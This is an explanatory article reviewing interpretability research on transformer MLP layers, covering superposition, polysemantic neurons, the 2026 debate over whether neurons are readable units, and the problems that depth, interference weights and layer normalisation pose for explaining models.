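When Yip and colleagues ran the model on all the inputs, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3–5%. They also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights alone, which was 48–70%, depending on the circle. A limit below 100% means that the explanation helps to bound the error, but these limits are far above the measured error. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to an incomplete understanding of how the errors of unevenly spaced rectangles cancel out.

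The averaging method's signal nearly vanishes when the two points lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the centre of the circle. The trained model's logits weakened less in these cases than this method alone would predict. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a small second component in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the signal for the correct answer where the main component is weak.

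They then trained the model from 151 random starting points. In 100 cases every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, and in 78 of these the phase doubling held closely on all the circles. So the explanation fits many of the trained models, but not all.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) studies a similar network and proves that if each neuron has random phases for its two inputs and an output phase equal to their sum, the network gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. This shows that the mechanism is sufficient for modular addition, but doesn't show that training always finds it. Both analyses depend on the task having a compact mathematical solution that researchers can recognise in the weights.

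### Removing the nonlinear function

Another approach is to change the layer so that the algebra works. Pearce and colleagues studied **bilinear MLPs**, which are gated MLP layers without σ:

m = W_out (Wx ⊙ Vx)

Such a layer is still not linear, because it multiplies inputs together, but the products expand exactly. Take the neuron with inputs 3 and −2 again, and suppose that both of its weighted sums are 3 − 2. Its output is

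(3 − 2)² = 3² + 2 · 3 · (−2) + (−2)² = 9 − 12 + 4 = 1

Each term depends on at most two inputs, so a three-dimensional table with one entry for each combination of an output and a pair of inputs describes the whole layer exactly.

To find out what drives the output in some direction, Pearce and colleagues combine the relevant parts of this table into one symmetric matrix Q and decompose it into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ:

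xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

Often only a few eigenvalues are large. In networks that classify handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors resembled pen strokes. Pearce and colleagues also trained a network to detect whether an image resembled one particular "1" or its negative. A single eigenvector, computed without any images, revealed the target.

Pearce and colleagues' main language example comes from a six-layer transformer trained on children's stories. One of its MLP layers reverses the expected sentiment after a word such as "not". An output feature that favours words like "good" and "safe" becomes active when a feature for negation and a feature favouring negative words occur together, and neither has much effect alone. An approximation based on the two leading eigenvectors correlated with the output feature's activation at 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.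 Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. They found the input and output features with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained on the model's activations, so the explanation depends on activations as well as weights.

Developers have to train a model with bilinear layers from the start, so these layers don't explain existing models. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, bilinear language models performed as well as gated ones when given equal training time, and marginally worse when given equal data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear models perform worse in some settings and proposes a different activation function to fix this. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), gated layers with a nonlinear function were still the default in deployed models in August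 2026. No equivalent table exists for those layers.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) also replaces the softmax in attention with a product of two linear attention patterns, so that this kind of algebra can be applied to the whole transformer. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the algebra to the activations of language models, where it can describe curved structures that single directions miss. This describes what a model represents, but not how its MLP layers compute it.

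### Looking for facts in the neurons

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) attempted the harder task of explaining how the MLP layers of an existing language model recall facts. They gave the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

They first narrowed the problem to explaining how five MLP layers convert a name into a sport. Two early attention layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6, counting from zero, then turn the name into a direction in the stream that represents the sport, and later heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

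The simplest possibility was that neurons that detect the full name add the stored facts about the person, as in the idealised "Michael Jordan" example. The same neurons should then matter for every fact about Jordan. The researchers replaced the activations of single neurons and measured the effect on several facts. They found little correlation between the neurons that mattered for one fact and those that mattered for another. The MLP layers also depended on one another's outputs, so the lookup did not happen in a single step.

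Next they considered a two-stage process, in which the first few MLP layers give each full name its own distinctive representation and the later layers look up the sport. This would keep "Michael Duncan" from counting as a basketball player just because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan are. The early layers did make the representations of full names differ from the sum of their parts. But a simple classifier could read the sport with growing accuracy in layers 2 to 4, which should have contained no information about it if the stages were separate. The strict version of the hypothesis was therefore wrong, and they could neither confirm nor rule out a looser one.

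Nanda and colleagues suspect there is little more to find in these layers. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so a model has to store each fact separately. Modular addition follows a rule that training can exploit, and parts of the rule may show up inside the network, but a list of unrelated facts gives training no reason to produce meaningful intermediate steps. The researchers also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, and these were no easier to interpret. None of this proves that the layers have no readable structure.

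They recommended treating these early layers as a lookup table and studying how later layers use the results. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and had seen little work that built on them. Nanda favoured other approaches, such as transcoders, which are simplified substitutes for MLP layers, and gave the study as one reason to move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as the Google DeepMind team publicly did in 2025.

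## Can individual neurons serve as the units of analysis?

Since no table of tokens describes an MLP layer, researchers have to split its activity into parts they can understand one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) sets three conditions for useful parts: (1) people should be able to describe which inputs activate a part, (2) they should be able to describe its effect on later layers in a way that fits those inputs, and (3) the parts together should account for much of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions.

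Neurons are the obvious candidates for units of analysis because the nonlinear function σ acts on each of them separately. If two ReLU neurons receive 3 and −2, they output 3 and 0, and each output depends only on that neuron's own input. If we instead describe the pair by its sum and difference, the inputs are 1 and 5, the outputs are 3 and 3, and neither output can be computed from the corresponding input alone. Researchers call the neurons a **privileged basis**, meaning that the architecture singles out these coordinates.

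### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is a convenient unit of analysis if it responds to only one kind of thing, but many neurons are **polysemantic**, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to ask for web pages). Someone who sees only that this neuron is active can't tell which of these the text contains.

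The best-known explanation is **superposition**. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. Korean text has the direction (1, 0), a citation has (0, 1), and an HTTP request has (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons are now polysemantic. A later layer can look for a feature by multiplying the two activities by the two numbers in its direction and adding the results, which gives the readings in this invented example:

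| Text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Korean reading | Citation reading | HTTP reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Citation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| HTTP request | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Korean and citation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The readings of 0.6 and 0.8 are interference. A later layer that ignores readings up to 0.8 still gets the right answer whenever only one feature is present. But when a Korean text contains a citation, the strongest reading is for an HTTP request that isn't there. If Korean texts with citations are rare, this mistake does little harm, and the model can represent a third feature. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are absent from most texts and seldom occur together.

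More dimensions greatly reduce interference between features. In a 768-dimensional space, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, so one active feature barely disturbs the readings for the others. But the disturbances add up, and with 100 features active at once, the typical interference is about 0.36.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons, with superposition, which is one explanation for it. Suppose two features have the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) in a space of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so there is no interference and no superposition. A researcher could separate the features just by rotating the coordinates.

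Neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, hoping to get readable neurons. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The reason can be seen in a model with a single neuron, either on or off, that has to predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different right answer. If the neuron is on only in A, the loss is zero in A and ln 3 in the other three situations, which the model can't tell apart, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model can narrow the answer to two options in every situation. The average loss is then only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

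### The verdict of 2023

Measurements from 2023 suggested that individual neurons are poor units of analysis. When Bricken and colleagues scored how well a person could interpret the neurons of their one-layer model, the median neuron got 0 out of 14 points. Researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "this neuron activates for military related words". Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

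*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports similar results for the image classifier AlexNet. Single neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, which are combinations of neurons that capture most of the variation in activity.

Much of the field switched to dictionaries of features that a second network learns from the model's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), a survey, still describes a consensus that researchers have to move beyond the neuron as a unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) gives polysemanticity as a reason to analyse the activation space as a whole.

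By then several teams had published evidence that neurons are better units than the 2023 results suggested. Participants in the debate that followed often conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that only a few neurons matter at a time, that people can describe what a neuron does, and that such descriptions explain how the model computes its answer.

### How many neurons matter at a time

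In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject. They used pairs of sentences such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". In harder examples, other nouns stand between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

To score a neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly it affects the choice of verb. For this estimate, they held the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of each neuron's activation function fixed, much as Golden did to get one matrix per token. They ranked the neurons on 300 sentence pairs for each type of sentence, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested them on 40 other pairs in the unsimplified model.

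The main test used mean ablation on all the neurons outside the circuit. If m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that the researchers ablated every neuron. With invented numbers, if m is 5 for the full model, 1 with every neuron ablated and 4.8 with only the circuit left, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second test ablated the circuit itself and left the other neurons alone, to see whether they could still do the task.

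About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from learned features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP layer's output, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations.

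These small circuits explain only a narrow contrast. A neuron that makes every verb more likely raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally, so it has no effect on m. Predicting that a verb comes next requires many more neurons.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead measured sparsity on general text, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of the model's MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. For every token, the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

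Two weeks later, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this figure came from a single model and covered only part of it. Each layer also has a shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues had left unchanged. With the shared expert included, about 18% of the model's active neurons are kept under the original rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% of them must be kept to stay within the same 2.9%.

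The group then tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured the share of neurons that must be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. This share fell with size in all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rose about 20-fold.

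| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In larger models, a full account of one prediction therefore involves a smaller share of the neurons but a larger number of them. At one second each, reading 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token would take more than three days. Researchers can avoid this by asking narrow questions, as Arora and colleagues did, but then they explain only one aspect of the prediction.

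A 2.9% rise in loss may also be more serious than it looks. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, noted that inserting a learned feature dictionary into a language model could raise the loss by what looked like a small amount, yet often made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq also suggested that destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-4 might not change its output very much, because the remaining 5% could handle most of the common predictions. If that is right, the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed could still matter for rarer abilities that hardly affect the average loss. The comparison across model sizes has the same weakness, since an equal rise in loss needn't mean equal damage in a small model and a large one.

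### Whether people can describe a neuron

Cammarata's essay is mainly about descriptions of neurons. A neuron in a gated MLP layer can have positive or negative activity, and Cammarata assesses these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% remained unexplained.

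The percentages depend on how far down the range of activity an auditor looks. One neuron responds to the Titanic at high activity, but also to other voyages and to steam engines at low activity. Cammarata's software also reported some unrelated jobs for this neuron, but these were often cases where the next word was "boat". The software missed the connection because it looked only at the preceding text. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and advises readers not to rely too much on a single score.

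Cammarata also reinterprets the examples that made superposition convincing. On this account, the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape they share. In another famous example, from 2019, Cammarata and Olah found that a car feature in Inception v1 seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, and they took this as a sign that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

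Many remaining cases fit a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect more things during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might take "iy" and "do it yourself" for an arbitrary mixture.

Cammarata attributes much of Inception v1's reputation for hard-to-interpret neurons to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. With architectural improvements like those in later networks, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, but these neurons did not combine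 unrelated things.

A broad enough description can fit almost any two things, so it needs to be tested on new cases. If the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape, it should also respond to a V that isn't part of a cat or a car. Tigges and colleagues ran tests of this general kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, then gave the descriptions to a separate judge model.

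Using a description, the judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. AI models could also use the descriptions to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The second result is impressive because a description that only summarised known examples would probably not lead to texts with stronger activations.

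The 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, which makes the judge's task easier. A passage about Colorado differs from a random passage in many ways but from a passage about Utah in only a few. Neurons that are rarely active are also harder to predict than the figure suggests. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron is active, searching all 1,000 passages would produce about 50 false alarms for one correct detection.

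Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activity into "modes" according to which earlier components drive it and which later ones use its output. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, and the others had a small number. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite position, treating many neurons as polysemantic, but reaches a compatible result. In three open models, its descriptions, which split a neuron's behaviour into several parts, predicted activity better than descriptions written in a single step.

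Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

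To see what each neuron contributes, researchers used the J-lens, a method for translating a model's internal vectors into words. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This answers the objection that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but only under a different standard, which allows the inputs to be unrelated as long as the neuron adds the same recognisable concept for both. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This addresses the worry that the same direction might mean different things in different layers.

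In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) analyze neurons' weights without running the model on any text. They convert a neuron's weights into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A neuron with one coherent meaning tends to have a few extreme scores among many small ones. Their method, ROTATE, searches for rotations of the weights that make the scores as uneven as possible, to separate the meanings a neuron mixes.

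There is also a theoretical argument for readable neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of a well-trained model that uses its full capacity. The stream needs more compression. In GPT-2 small, for example, about 37,000 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions. Superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. This expectation is based partly on toy models, but it would explain how researchers could find overlapping directions in the stream and still find readable neurons.

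The evidence so far depends on the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on random words, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, and malicious prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These are the cases where people most want to predict a model's behaviour. The post also proposes that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

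In mixture-of-experts models, some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. inneratom-ai found that experts' neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, the group replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't yet tried this on the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The group has also announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

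### From descriptions to an explanation

Describing every neuron in a network doesn't necessarily explain how the network computes its answer. In the small network for modular addition, a frequency and a phase describe each neuron almost completely, but they explain little about the computation until someone notices that the sum over all the neurons approximates an integral. Similarly, a researcher could have a sensible label for every active neuron in a language model and still not know why the model ranks one answer above another.

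A test by Tigges and colleagues partly closes this gap. They ablated a neuron, then replaced its activity with values that a model had predicted for each token from the neuron's written description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could have repaired. If ablation did 100 units of damage and the best possible replacement could repair 80, the description repaired about 58. The description therefore captures much of the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. The test replaced single neurons, and errors could build up if thousands were replaced at once.

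Arora and colleagues traced the steps a model takes to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, for example from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found small groups of neurons for the separate steps, such as one that maps the city to its state. Changing the activity of these neurons changed the model's answer. This is direct evidence that neurons can be the units of an explanation, because the intervention tests a predicted intermediate step as well as the final answer.

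Factual recall is harder to explain through individual neurons, as Nanda and colleagues found when they looked for neurons that recognise an athlete's full name. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. However, they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can interpret their contributions even though many neurons are involved. This explains what the neurons add once they are active. To explain the lookup itself, researchers would also have to show why one name activates these neurons and a similar name doesn't.

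Another difficulty is that a vector's effect can change with its strength and with the other vectors added to it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. At four different strengths, it steered the model towards four different tasks. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These vectors were trained to behave this way, so a neuron's output vector may well have more consistent effects. Still, a label for that vector doesn't establish how it will affect later layers at every strength and in every combination.

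The *Neuron Persona Library* tested each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B by adding the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, scaled to about the stream's own length, and asking the model "Who are you?" It then repeated the test with the vector subtracted. In about 4% of the replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, and one neuron produced "I am a smallpox virus." An effect from such a strong push doesn't show that the neuron plays any role in how the model normally answers the question.

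A neuron can be useful without a full explanation if it reliably indicates or causes something. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, the neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained steering vectors. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

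Outside researchers disagreed about how much Cammarata's essay changes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports several reactions from an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Cammarata counts neurons that have a recognisable job, which leaves out how the neurons work together.

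## What does stacking many layers add to the difficulty?

Someone with a reliable description of every neuron and attention head would still have to work out how these parts affect one another across dozens of layers. Some of the difficulties caused by depth appear even in models without MLP layers.

### Counting the routes

Path expansion produces one term for each route through an attention-only model. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, a route has 1 + H options at each layer, because it can go through any one of the H heads or skip the layer. A model with L layers therefore has (1 + H)ᴸ routes. Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, which gives 97⁹⁶, or about 5 × 10¹⁹⁰, without counting routes through its MLP layers.

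The number of routes through exactly n heads is C(L, n) Hⁿ:

| Heads on the route | 2 layers of 12 heads | 96 layers of 96 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 9,216 |
| 2 | 144 | 42 million |
| 3 | none | 126 billion |
| Any number | 169 | 5 × 10¹⁹⁰ |

Most of these routes probably contribute almost nothing. A head takes in only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands, so a signal is likely to weaken at every head. Transformers are a type of residual network, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes 2016 research showing that residual networks behave like collections of shallow networks, and that the effective paths for the training signal are far shorter than the full stack of layers.

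The test that Elhage and colleagues used for virtual attention heads can measure this without listing any routes. Each further run adds back the head outputs saved in the previous run, which includes routes that pass through one more head. The change in loss between runs is the marginal effect of the added routes, and a 96-layer model would need 98 runs to cover every route length.

Elhage and colleagues found that routes through two heads had little effect in their two-layer model, but suspected that such routes matter more in larger models. To see why they could, consider an invented example in which each head reduces a signal to 1% of its size and different routes push the logits in unrelated directions, so that the total grows only with the square root of the number of routes. In the two-layer model, the one-head routes would add up to 5% of the original signal and the two-head routes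 to 0.1%. In the 96-layer model, the one-head routes would add up to 96%, the two-head routes to 65% and the three-head routes to 36%. Routes through ten or more heads, which are nearly all of the 10¹⁹⁰ routes, would add up to only about 0.03%. Two-head routes can therefore matter a great deal in a deep model even if they are negligible in a small one, although most of the deep model's routes are still negligible.

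The test gives one total for all routes of the same length, and it leaves out Q- and K-composition, which are even harder to expand. An attention score compares two streams, so every route into one stream pairs with every route into the other. One head in the last of 96 layers therefore has 97¹⁹⁰ pairs of routes, or about 3 × 10³⁷⁷.

Single heads may also be the wrong units for such a list. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into small parts with specific roles. In the attention layers, these parts typically spanned several heads, so a list of routes through single heads would split such a role across several entries.

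### A crowded stream

All of these routes share one residual stream. In a 50-layer model with four MLP neurons per stream dimension in each layer, the stream at layer 25 contains the summed outputs of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and a similar number of neurons in later layers take their inputs from it. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a bottleneck activation for this reason and expect it to be unusually hard to interpret. A direction that a researcher finds at layer 25 could come from any earlier layer and affect any later one.

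Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads remove earlier layers' output. Some neurons have output weights that point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so they subtract the direction that activates them. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues, which would have a similar effect.

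*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found a related pattern across whole layers of Llama 3.1 70B. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half of the model added vectors that pointed partly against the current stream, which suggests that they were erasing information. From around the middle onward, layers mostly strengthened what was already there. The measure is crude, because a layer that erases one feature and writes another gets a single score for both.

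### Virtual weights and interference weights

One way to avoid the crowding problem is to ignore the stream's contents and calculate how strongly each earlier part connects to each later one. These connections are called **virtual weights**. If u is the output vector of a neuron in layer 3 and v is the list of input weights of a neuron in layer 20, the virtual weight between them is the dot product v · u. It gives the direct effect of the first neuron's activity on the second neuron's input, however many layers lie between them. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons, so it has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers, five times its number of parameters.

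Many of these connections may be accidents. Because of superposition, two unrelated vectors in the stream usually overlap a little, so the virtual weight between them is not zero. **Interference weights** are virtual weights that connect interpretable parts but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them a central obstacle to moving from explaining single predictions to explaining the model in general.

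In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream. They replaced the MLP layer's neurons with 4,096 learned features, keeping a correction term so that the predictions stayed the same. They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

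They gave each weight two scores. Its effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a weight w that acts directly on the logit of one token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

Here s is the activity at the source of the connection, p is the probability the model gives to the target token, and E is the average over many texts. With w = 1 and s = 1, the effectiveness is 0.125 if p is always 0.5, but only 0.0005 if p is always 0.001. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never a plausible next token when its source is active.

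The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. A harmful weight has a negative score, because the model predicts better without it. This score takes much more computation for most weights, since the same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other routes lower the probability of "utions", and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

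A weight's size is sometimes a useful guide. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and these weights were ineffective and harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

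Routes can also cancel each other. One feature responded mainly to line breaks in code, yet its largest positive weights came from token positions. Position reached the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancelled, leaving a roughly constant sum. Someone who looked at either route alone would have concluded that the feature depended strongly on position.

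Removing interference still didn't make the model small enough to read. Deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half had positive average helpfulness. More encouragingly, about 2.4% of the sample accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, although removing many weights at once may have effects that single removals don't predict.

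Turner and colleagues think that progress requires better units than their tokens and features, and that a better way of scoring weights would not help much. Some of their learned features were still polysemantic. Their scoring also takes too much compute to apply in full to frontier models. The problem is larger in a deep model because virtual weights connect every pair of layers.

### Layer normalisation

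The tiny model had no layer normalisation, so its virtual weights were fixed numbers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer first divides the stream by a measure of its size, and everything in the stream affects that size.

A simplified version of normalization divides a vector by its length. Suppose one component writes 3 to the first dimension of the stream and another writes 4 to the second. The length is 5, so the next layer receives 0.6 and 0.8. Without the second component, the length would be 3 and the first number would be 1. The second component therefore lowers the first number from 1 to 0.6 without writing to that dimension. In this way, nearly every component can affect nearly every later one.

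Researchers usually handle this by recording the scale factor for a text and treating it as a constant. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that without an approximation like this, a transformer can't be split cleanly into separate paths. But the approximation can be poor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested it by estimating the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 small on the logit of the correct token. They compared the estimates made with a constant scale to the true effects, which they measured by removing each head's output and recalculating the scale. The average difference was about 49% of the average true effect.

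They also tried to remove the problem by replacing the varying scale with a constant in GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the models, so they changed one normalisation step at a time and trained the model a little further after each change. On a filtered collection of text, the final loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. With no varying scale left, the estimates of direct effects became exact.

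The largest converted model failed badly on a few texts that the filter had removed. Its average loss on the unfiltered collection was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model, although the median loss hardly changed. The conversion also produces a new model whose internals are only similar to the original's, so a circuit found in it needs to be checked in the original too.

### How representations change and errors build up

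A researcher following a feature through the layers also has to know whether its direction changes. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* cites measurements in which representations in neighbouring layers had a similarity above 0.99 after a simple linear transformation aligned them. Some of this similarity is expected because most layers add a fairly small vector to a large one.

Small changes add up, though. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer turns the stream's direction in the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia. The first and last layers turned it by almost 90°. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between each turned it by a similar, smaller angle, roughly 26°. The remaining tokens, which hardly changed in the middle layers, were usually the first in a document. If every 26° turn went in a new,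 unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the stream and its starting point would fall to about 0.35 after ten layers. A feature can keep its direction while the rest of the stream changes this much, but researchers have to check this for each feature.

Approximation errors also add up. Suppose a researcher replaces each of 96 layers with a simpler substitute that introduces an error of 1% of the stream's size. The errors total about 10% if they are unrelated and 96% if they all point the same way. If each layer also enlarges the errors it receives by 5%, the total is more than 20 times the size of the stream. Which case applies depends on how later layers respond to the errors, so researchers can't find out by testing each substitute separately.

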